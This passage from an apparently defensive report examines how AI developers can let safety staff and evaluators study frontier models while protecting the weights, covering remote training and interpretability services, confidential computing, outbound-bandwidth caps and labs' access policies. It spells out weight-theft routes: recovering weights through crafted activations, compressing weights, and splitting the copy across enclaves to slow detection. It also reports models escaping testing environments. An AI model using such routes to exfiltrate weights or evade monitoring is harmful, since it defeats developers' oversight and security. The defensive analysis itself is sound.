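1. Her program sends examples of the text the model should produce. The server runs the model on them and calculates the gradients.
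2. Her program tells the server to update the model with those gradients.
3. She sends the updated model a prompt and reads the answer to see whether the training is working.
4. She saves the result. The server keeps the file and returns only its address, which she can use to continue later.

The service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original grid of weights W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. If W is 16,384 numbers wide and high and the thin grids are 32 numbers across, B and A together hold about 1 million numbers, compared with 268 million in W. A developer could therefore keep one copy of the original model and a small addition for each newcomer. LoRA doesn't match full training for every purpose, though Thinking Machines believes it does for many important ones. Together AI's *API Reference* lists similar functions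 for a training server that can also change all the weights.

Researchers often want to train a model towards their own goal, expressed as a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. If they uploaded code to calculate the loss, it would run next to the weights. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes a way to avoid this. The server sends the researcher's computer ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. The researcher's computer calculates the loss and how fast it changes with each ℓ, and returns only those slopes.

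Suppose a researcher's loss is the sum of the squares of ℓ, and ℓ is −1 for one token and −3 for another. The loss is 10 and the slopes are −2 and −6. The server then trains on −2ℓ₁ − 6ℓ₂, treating the slopes as fixed. By the chain rule of calculus, this gives exactly the same gradients as her original loss, although the server never receives her code. The method needs 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and can take up to three times as long.

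Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference for the training functions, also describes custom losses that run on the server and avoid the extra step. A developer with secret weights should allow only server-side losses it has reviewed.

Tinker would need other changes too, because it serves open-weight models and lets customers download the models they train. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes how to download either the small LoRA addition or a complete model with the addition merged in. The merged model contains the original weights in slightly altered form, so a developer would have to remove the option to download it. The developer should also change how long saved models last. By default they never expire, though users can set a limit of between one hour and ten years. In a surge, dozens of newcomers may train versions without safeguards, and anyone who later takes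 over one of their accounts could use the versions they forgot to delete.

The design works for very large models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 and made it available for fine-tuning on Tinker, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives its size as a trillion parameters. Tinker's record is good evidence that researchers can work this way. But anyone can download Inkling, so thieves have no reason to attack the service for its weights, and the record is almost no evidence that the service would withstand a dishonest employee.

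Even if a service is perfectly secure, someone can use its answers to train another model, which is called distillation. Thinking Machines did something similar openly. Axios reports that it used data generated by other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. Inside a developer, distillation would be hard to distinguish from a broad capability evaluation, since both involve sending a model huge numbers of questions on many subjects. The security team should know which large evaluations to expect and investigate any others.

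### Sending interpretability code to the model

The functions in Tinker's training reference don't let a researcher read or change activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which has funding from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models running on shared computers. Researchers send it experiments written with NNsight, a programming tool.

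In one example, a researcher gives the Llama 3.1 8B model the words "The truth is the" and forces three of the numbers in one layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, so that it produces "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment runs in these steps:

1. She writes a few lines that name the layer, the three positions and the new value.
2. NNsight records the lines without running them. It turns them into an intervention graph, a list of operations and of the points where each connects to the model's own calculation.
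3. On her own computer, she can check the experiment with stand-ins that have the right dimensions but contain no real values.
4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
5. NDIF's computers run the model and carry out her operations at the right moments.
6. She gets back only the values she marked for saving, in this case the model's output.

A list of known operations is much easier to check than a program that could do anything. It also lets many people safely share one running model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system described in 2021. Garçon ran whatever code researchers gave it, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fills at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Fifty newcomers with their own copies would need at least 650 chips just to hold the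 weights.

NDIF's safeguards mainly stop users from interfering with each other. Users work with a copy of the shared model's parameters, so they cannot alter the model itself. This protects well against tampering but not against theft, because a copy is as useful to a thief as the original. A developer with secret weights would have to stop users from saving parameters as results.

That would still not be enough, because exported activations can reveal the weights. A researcher who can also set activations can recover the weights with almost no calculation. If she sets one input of a grid of weights to 1 and the others to 0, the output is one column of the grid. Each step looks like an ordinary experiment, so checking them one at a time would probably miss the theft, and the developer still needs a limit on outbound data.

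Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the design for secret models. The code is open source, but NDIF itself does not serve such models, so a developer would have to run its own version and add these restrictions.

### Protecting weights from the people who run the machines

Services like Tinker and NDIF have to trust their administrators. The chips need unencrypted weights to calculate with, so someone who controls the machine may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this:

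1. The chip sets up a sealed area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.
2. It takes a digital fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
3. A separate computer compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If it matches, that computer sends the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the sealed area. Prompts arrive encrypted, and answers leave encrypted.

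An administrator who altered the software would change its fingerprint and would not get the key. Fewer people would then have access to the raw weights in practice, so fewer would need the deepest vetting. A developer could also run a safety service on rented machines without trusting the owner's staff, which would help if a surge needed more capacity than the developer's own data centres had.

Confidential computing does not protect against approved software that is badly designed. If the service still has a download function, the chip will encrypt the weights and deliver them to anyone who uses that function. Confidential computing can therefore supplement a carefully restricted service but cannot replace one.

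Gekker and colleagues describe joint projects by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into production. They warn of a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Current work mostly concerns inference, meaning running a finished model, and much less of it protects training and research. Chips from different manufacturers also lack a common standard for attestation.

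The sealed area's unsolved problems matter a lot to safety staff. An incident investigator may want to see what was in the machine's memory, but the sealed area is designed to prevent anyone from looking. Monitoring tools have to work inside it. Each software change needs a new approval, which is tolerable for a service that changes monthly but not for a researcher who changes her code every hour.

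Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to stop an attacker from combining harmless operations to steal the weights. The chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does, or the developer could merge many operations into one larger program and verify that program. Both suit work that repeats the same steps. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such methods are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

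A proposed device called a secure weight module would go further by storing the weights and doing all the calculation inside tamper-resistant hardware, with no operating system and only a few permitted functions. Gekker and colleagues expect a full version to be several years away. They cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop.

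The module would probably suit customers better than evaluators. The module's designers might add noise to the model's outputs, hide its written reasoning and return only the most likely tokens to make the model harder to reconstruct, but evaluators often need the information these measures remove. Interpretability staff would need functions that the module leaves out on purpose. The developer would therefore have to keep another copy of the weights for them under different protection, and a determined thief would presumably go after that copy instead.

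### An enclave with a slow way out

A limit on outbound data slows a theft even if every other protection fails, because it does not depend on recognising stolen data. Hardware enforces the limit, so software inside the enclave cannot raise it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues makes this limit the last line of defence for the weights.

The time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the bandwidth limit. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), copying it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

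Activations can take up even more space. If the model has 100 layers and 16,384 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, saving all of them takes 16,384 × 2 × 100 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes per token.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 93 days | 22 hours |
| Weights compressed to half a byte per parameter | 0.5 TB | 46 days | 11 hours |
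| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 303 days | 3 days |
| Activations from one layer at the last token of 10,000 texts | 328 MB | 44 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 10,000 written answers of 500 tokens each (at 4 bytes per token) | 20 MB | 3 minutes | 2 seconds |

The activations for a million tokens, only several novels' worth of text, take up more than three times as much space as the weights. Interpretability analysis therefore has to run inside the enclave unless the researcher already knows which layer and tokens she needs. In that case, she can export a small selection and, for example, train a simple lie detector on it outside the enclave. Training a sparse autoencoder there on that layer's activations for a billion tokens would require exporting 33 TB, which would take more than eight years at 1 Mbit/s.

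The half-byte row matters because a thief who can run code in the enclave could compress the weights first. Inkling, for instance, comes in 16-bit and 4-bit versions, and the 4-bit version needs about half a byte per parameter. A developer should base its limit on the smallest version that still works well. It also has to count every copy of the weights. If two enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1 Mbit/s connection, a thief with access to both can take half the file from each and finish in 23 days instead of 46.

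The times in the table also assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would stop everyone else's work and attract attention. A thief who avoided notice by using only a tenth of it would need 463 days to copy the compressed weights at 1 Mbit/s, and by then a better model would probably have replaced them. At 100 Mbit/s, the same theft would take less than five days. The 100 Mbit/s limit mostly gives an alert security team time to respond, so it is a poor choice for a company whose team is already overstretched by a surge.

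A slow connection is enough when people read the output themselves. At 1 Mbit/s, an enclave can send out about 31,000 tokens per second, far more than fifty evaluators can read. Automated tests produce much more text. If an evaluation runs an AI agent a thousand times and each run logs a million tokens, the logs total 4 gigabytes and take nine hours to send. It would be better to search the logs inside the enclave and send out only the suspicious passages.

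Thiergart and colleagues suggest another way to save data when the protected model is helping with research. The model could write only a high-level plan, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. This doesn't help someone who is evaluating the protected model itself.

An outbound limit works only if the model is much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave. Serving millions of customers may require a much faster connection, and a thief can then attack the customer-facing servers instead of the slow research enclave. The limit is most useful for a model that only the company's own staff use, as may well be the case in a surge before release. It would still not stop the theft of short secrets, such as a ten-kilobyte training recipe, which would leave in less than a tenth of a second.

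Capping a connection is not technically difficult. The draft standard leaves the threshold open because the right value depends on the model's size and how long the developer needs to prevent theft of the weights. A developer can already make an initial estimate from the table.

### What health research has already tried

Medical researchers similarly need to analyse patient records that they must not take away. Many of the secure systems they use follow the Five Safes, a framework from the UK's Office for National Statistics that divides controls into safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. For an AI developer, these correspond roughly to the task, the vetting, the research environment, the detail a person can see and the results that leave the environment.

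It helps to judge the five controls together. If a newcomer has passed only basic checks, the developer can give her a stricter environment and smaller outputs instead of making her wait, then relax these limits if a task requires it.

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analysing general practitioners' records, lets researchers write code for data they never see. They develop their analysis on invented records with the same structure as the real ones. The platform then runs the code on the real records inside a secure system, and trained staff check the results before releasing them. At an AI developer, researchers can develop their code on a small open-weight model instead of invented records.

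Testing code on dummy data catches crashes and misspelled names, but not surprises in the real records. Similarly, an experiment may run perfectly on a small model but produce nonsense on the large one, for instance because the behaviour of interest appears in a different layer. The researcher then has to revise her code and wait for somebody to check her results again.

An AI developer can avoid much of that delay. Somebody has to check every result from health data, however small, because one line in a table can identify a patient, but a thief would learn almost nothing about a trillion weights from one accuracy score. The developer can therefore let small files of ordinary numerical results leave automatically and rely on the outbound limit. It should reserve human checks for large files and for text that might contain a training method or a working attack.

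OpenSAFELY also shows that people can build such a system during an emergency. It began in 2020 in response to Covid-19 and published its first large study that May. It started so quickly partly because it ran where the records were already stored and its users mostly needed established statistical methods. A developer with a working cluster and a list of routine experiments might move similarly fast, but it would be unwise to count on that for interpretability, where researchers keep inventing new methods.

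### Does good tooling remove the trade-off?

For people who query or fine-tune a model, good tools remove most of the conflict between security and speed, and can even make restricted access the better choice. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running an experiment on one's own machine with sending it to NDIF, using models of up to 66 billion parameters. Loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size on one's own machine, but was negligible on NDIF because the model was already running. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

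In one experiment, NDIF was much faster than Petals, a system that sends activations to the researcher's computer to be changed there, because NDIF changed them next to the model and returned only a final score. Keeping activations on the model's server therefore saves time as well as protecting the weights. However, the experiment tested only a single standard technique and included no wait for code approval.

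Good tools may also help new researchers get started faster. In a survey of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still used weak models, even though much better open-weight ones were available. They think engineering difficulty is part of the reason. A newcomer who can send an experiment to a running model doesn't have to learn how to split the model across dozens of chips.

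Engineers have to build the research environment long before researchers benefit from it. Suppose six engineers need four months to build a fine-tuning and interpretability service, or 24 person-months of work. If each newcomer who uses it can start a month sooner than someone who needs vetting for raw weight access, the service saves as much time as it took to build once 24 newcomers have used it. But if the engineers start on the first day of a three-month surge, they finish a month after it ends. They also need raw weight access for some of the work, so they have to go through the most thorough vetting.

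Code review can become the next bottleneck. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day and the reviewers can handle μ per day, the simplest queueing model gives an average delay of 1/(μ − λ) days, including the review itself. Suppose the reviewers can handle 40 requests a day and each researcher submits one a day. With 29 researchers, the average delay is about 44 minutes of an eight-hour day. If the surge adds ten more researchers, the delay rises to a full working day, and with more than 40 in total, the backlog keeps growing.

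A developer should therefore add reviewers before it adds researchers, or reduce the number of requests that need human review. An intervention graph that uses only familiar operations and returns a few kilobytes could be approved automatically. Reviewers would then have time for unusual requests.

Debugging is slower too, because a researcher can't pause the program and inspect its values. She can use NNsight's stand-ins to catch grids with incompatible sizes, but not to catch a wrong choice of layer. Detailed error messages would help, but security staff may worry that a dishonest researcher could make a program fail on purpose with weights in the message. At one kilobyte per message, stealing 1 TB would take a billion failures. A developer can therefore allow detailed messages as long as they count towards the outbound limit and someone notices when a program fails thousands of times.

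Tools help least with experiments that nobody foresaw. Suppose a model has started to deceive its testers, and a researcher wants to retrain it while measuring how strongly certain activations signal a lie. Tinker's method for custom losses gives her only token probabilities, so she can't include the activations. Fireworks AI, which offers the same method, also supports losses based on pooled hidden states (activations combined across a text). That might be enough for her experiment, but not for one that depends on individual tokens. Someone would have to extend the service during the crisis, when new questions tend to come up.

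The developer therefore needs a small team with raw weight access to run unusual experiments for other people. If five people can each handle two experiments a week, they can serve 40 newcomers who each need about one a month. The team should record the requests it gets and add the common ones to the service, or they will soon take up all of the team's time.

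## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set staff access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published how many of their employees can copy the weights of their most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI say more than one person must approve access to weights, and Google DeepMind has published the security levels it considers appropriate as models become more capable. Outsiders know more about who can read the companies' code and internal discussions, because former employees have talked to reporters and security researchers have broken in.

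| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get raw weight access? | No figure published | No figure published | No figure published |
| Who approves it? | Two people | Several people, number not given | Not stated in the 2025 framework |
| Which insiders should the protections stop? | Reportedly only unsophisticated ones | Insiders in general | Depends on the RAND level chosen for the model |
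| What do new safety staff and fellows get? | Staff: not published. Fellows: mostly public models | Staff: access project by project for sensitive work. Fellows: no internal systems | Not published |
| What do embedded evaluators get? | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Access limited to agreed topics | A general pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators |

Most of this table is based on the companies' own statements. The last row is better supported because some of the evaluators have published their terms.

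### Who can copy the weights

Anthropic tightened its protection of weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called the new standard AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. The announcement described more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise any access to the weights, employees' computers could run only approved software, and Anthropic had begun to cap the data leaving the systems that held the weights.

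Anthropic called these outbound limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to copy a model before anyone noticed. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists similar protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts them, monitors them continuously, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. In December 2025 OpenAI also mentioned controls on outbound data and an insider-risk programme. Neither document specifies how many people must approve access or whether they can come from the requester's own team, which would weaken the protection.

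OpenAI's framework also refers to SOC 2 Type II, a standard audit in which an outside firm checks whether a company's controls worked as described over several months. This provides some verification, but confirming that two people approved every request does not test whether a spy could have obtained both approvals.

Google DeepMind described staff access most clearly in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024. Level 2 barred anyone outside the core research team from accessing raw weights on their own, except where the business needed it. Level 3 extended the rule to the core team and put a time limit on exceptions. Later versions replaced these descriptions with RAND's security levels (SLs). The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, SL3 for one that substantially speeds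 up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research.

Google DeepMind's 2025 text is less useful for planning staff access than its 2024 text. A manager could tell from the 2024 text whether a newcomer would need a second person's approval, but the 2025 text only refers them to RAND's report. Both versions describe what Google DeepMind thinks it should do as models improve, so neither is evidence of what it does now.

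Meta's 2025 framework gives fewer people access to more dangerous models. It restricts a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. This makes theft harder, but if applied literally, it would also cut off safety staff just when Meta discovered that it needed them. The other companies' rules could have the same effect if their security teams respond to a dangerous model by reducing the number of people with access.

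### Which insiders the protections should stop

Shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders the standard had to protect against. The earlier wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, including anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access to them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, objected that Anthropic was weakening the standard just before it had to meet it.

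He had a point, because the new wording left out the people best placed to steal a model. In Anthropic's defence, the change only limited what the company claimed, and two-person approval still applied to everyone. Admitting that it probably can't stop its own engineers is also more useful to planners than claiming it can stop everybody. But ASL-3 with this exclusion falls short of RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders, and the similar names make the two easy to confuse.

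Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and drops an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. If protection against insiders falls short, Anthropic therefore now mainly has to disclose and explain the shortfall. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, Anthropic reportedly claims protection only against unsophisticated insiders.

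If "unsophisticated" still has its 2025 meaning, a red-teamer who can only query the model belongs to the group that Anthropic claims it can stop. An engineer who can request access to the machines that process the weights is not in that group, so Anthropic has to rely more on vetting and on alert colleagues. Adding fifty such red-teamers would therefore change Anthropic's stated security position less than adding five such engineers.

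OpenAI's claim is broader and less detailed. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, as The Indian Express reported. Outsiders can't check that claim because it doesn't specify which attacks should fail. At Google DeepMind, protection against insiders depends on the RAND security level, and SL2 does little against a dishonest employee. A jury convicted a former Google engineer of thefts that happened before the company published its framework, so they can't be used to judge how well the framework works.

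### What employees can read

City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that by 2025 OpenAI was using a system called information tenting, in which only people formally admitted to a project could see its material or discuss it. OpenAI had used the system for o1, a model released in 2024. It also developed sensitive projects on offline systems and introduced fingerprint scans. City AM reported that the rules frustrated some teams and slowed their work together, but did not say by how much.

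In November 2026 Reuters described OpenAI as much more open. Five people familiar with its practices said its code was widely readable because the company kept most of it in a single repository. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, the company's messaging system.

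OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. One of Reuters's sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The 2025 and 2026 reports are therefore compatible. OpenAI seems to have tightly restricted access to a few projects and left a great deal of other material open to its engineers.

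The reply doesn't fully settle who has access to the weights, because people who can change the code that runs beside them effectively have raw weight access too. Permission to read a repository doesn't include permission to change what runs on the training machines, and OpenAI may well restrict such changes tightly. But it has not said how many people can make them, which would be more useful to a planner than knowing where the files are stored.

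Wide internal access also helps outsiders who take over an employee's account. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to get into internal systems, including the main repository. OpenAI thanked the firm and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that independent researchers had found flaws exposing employees' messages and the company's code. Those researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their warnings.

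Anthropic has had a similar problem. The start-up Cathedral Systems said in October 2026 that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the breach was, and no independent investigator has settled the matter. None of these intruders claimed to have copied weights, so their success is evidence about context access, which both labs have found the hardest kind to contain.

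Frenkel and colleagues describe emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring or securing new models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. According to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security. When one of the people who make security decisions is also responsible for releasing products on time, requests for stricter rules and for more safety staff can be refused to meet a release date.

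### What tighter security did to research

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from their testing environments in 2026, and the companies changed their research systems in response. OpenAI has published the most about the research it delayed to do this. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring.

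A pause like this can help safety staff. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved, which gave evaluators time to study a model that wasn't changing. Right after the July incident, OpenAI also stopped running its most capable models on research clusters wherever a run could execute code. This probably hurt safety staff, because evaluators need such runs to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new standards but did not say how much of the delay affected safety work rather than other research.

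OpenAI paused training again in late September and restarted it on October 1 under a new rule that its most advanced models would train without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a replacement for the live internet, which the company calls an "offline world". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the offline world consists of stored and indexed web pages, and models can still use browsers and write code inside it. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation.

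An evaluator can use a stored page to test whether a model finds and understands information, but the page can't react as a real website would. A researcher who needs a page outside the collection presumably has to ask someone to add it. These limits affect many people. An OpenAI security engineer, quoted anonymously in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), wrote that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train, and that these environments depend on many different tools.

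Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean relocating research teams to them, and he doubted that the gain was worth the disruption for a company acting alone. OpenAI took the milder step of cutting off the environments in which models act. Nothing in its announcement requires researchers to move to the data centres, and even the draft SL5 standard would not require it.

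Small changes to research tools may now take longer too. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified sandboxes (closed environments for testing models) to suit their work, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The old practice was dangerous, but it let a researcher fix a tool in an afternoon. Newcomers now need to know who reviews such fixes and how long the review takes.

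In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research, when it stays in a sandbox; internal deployment, when employees use it under close monitoring; and release to customers. Safety staff have to examine a model before it moves to the next stage. If there are too few of them, other employees wait longer to use the new model in their work, so the rest of the company also benefits when safety staff get access quickly.

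Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to security in August 2026, according to one of Reuters's sources. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the same month. Moving existing staff avoids most of the wait for vetting. OpenAI has not published how many engineers it moved, and neither company has described what happened to the engineers' previous work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, that the company also delayed the first phase of training a recent model to allow for more security.

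Mills also reports a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future models for internal use only. If they did, customers would no longer find faults, and only employees and invited evaluators could study the models. How much anyone could learn about them would then depend on the rules for staff access.

### What new staff and fellows receive

None of the three companies has published what a new safety employee can access in the first week or how long the wait for access is. The reports on OpenAI suggest that newcomers got broad access to code early but had to wait to be admitted to each sensitive project. They could read a lot about old models but very little about the new one. In a surge, safety staff mostly need information about the new model.

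The companies have been clearer about the access they give fellows, who are outside researchers on temporary programmes. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-weight models and public interfaces. OpenAI's safety fellowship, announced in 2026, offers credits for the company's public interface but no access to internal systems. These limits keep the security risk very low and let fellows start at once. But a fellow who joins the company in an emergency has never used its internal tools and still needs vetting for deeper access.

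Anthropic has also tried giving outside safety researchers employee-level access to its models for their own research. This shows that a company can give such access to people it does not employ, although doing so for a few trusted researchers is much easier than for fifty newcomers.

### What embedded evaluators have received

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By late November both companies had started doing so, on very different terms.

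| Evaluator and company | What they examine | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and records of flagged behaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests of whether models behave as intended) | A handful of models with their written reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
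| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Model internals |

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the AI evaluator METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment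 risks.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Even the highest tier probably excludes raw weight access. Anthropic compares METR's access to that of its own risk assessment teams, which have no obvious need to copy the weights.

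METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, with less information. For a 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is enough to judge whether an argument is coherent. But METR saw only what Anthropic chose to share or what METR knew to ask about, and an evaluator who can see the internal tools as an employee does can find a problem that nobody thought to mention.

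OpenAI announced its four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and described their access as deep. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of resources that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, but each evaluator gets only what it needs for its agreed task.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the evaluator Transluce, describes narrower limits and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. The staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them.

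Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. If a new evaluator needed two weeks to learn the internal tools, that would take up a third of Transluce's time but only about an eighth of Apollo's. A short pilot therefore loses much of its value to learning the tools, even with generous access. Transluce's planned return in early 2027 would be more productive if the same people came back.

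The rules for talking to employees have drawn the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

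Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong about projects they know only in part. But it gives OpenAI control over findings that rest on testimony alone, which may be the ones most damaging to it. Apollo's main protection is that it can publicly report a refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

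The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement did not keep Altman's promise and that METR's task was narrower than the one it had proposed. He also quoted three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed for allegedly sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. The researchers dispute the allegation, and they argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. The three have a grievance against the company, but the terms published by Transluce and Apollo support their argument.

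OpenAI has legitimate reasons for caution, since every embedded evaluator is another insider and attackers also target the evaluators' own organisations. METR disclosed that during 2026 attackers stole a key it used for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Both companies therefore have evaluators work on the premises with company equipment, and OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that embedding can therefore combine deeper access with stronger security. An evaluator who reads internal documents on a company laptop has less opportunity to leak them than one who receives copies by email.

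This argument supports giving evaluators access to more context, including Slack, as long as they read it inside the company's systems. It is a weaker reason to limit which employees they may talk to, because an employee who wants to leak something can do so without an evaluator. Anthropic's arrangement suggests that wider access can work, though by late November it had been running for less than six weeks.

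In September, Google signed the same White House accord as Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord's general pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators commits Google to less than the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised.

### How secure the companies are in practice

Outside estimates of the companies' security levels are informed guesses. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, placed a fictional leading American developer at about SL2 in early 2026. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a research lab that had grown very fast and concentrated on beating its competitors.

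The published facts about Anthropic are consistent with a level below SL3, since it claims no protection against its most capable insiders. OpenAI's level is harder to judge because the break-ins exposed code and messages, while the company keeps its weights elsewhere, possibly behind much better defences. Google DeepMind has disclosed too little about its internal practice to support an estimate. No theft of weights from any of the three is known, but this is weak evidence of security because such a theft can go unnoticed.

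Embedded evaluators could replace some of this guesswork, but few are assigned to do so. thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, reported at least quarterly, of how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether models behave as intended. Those three priorities don't include human access to the weights, though METR's broad task at Anthropic could include it.

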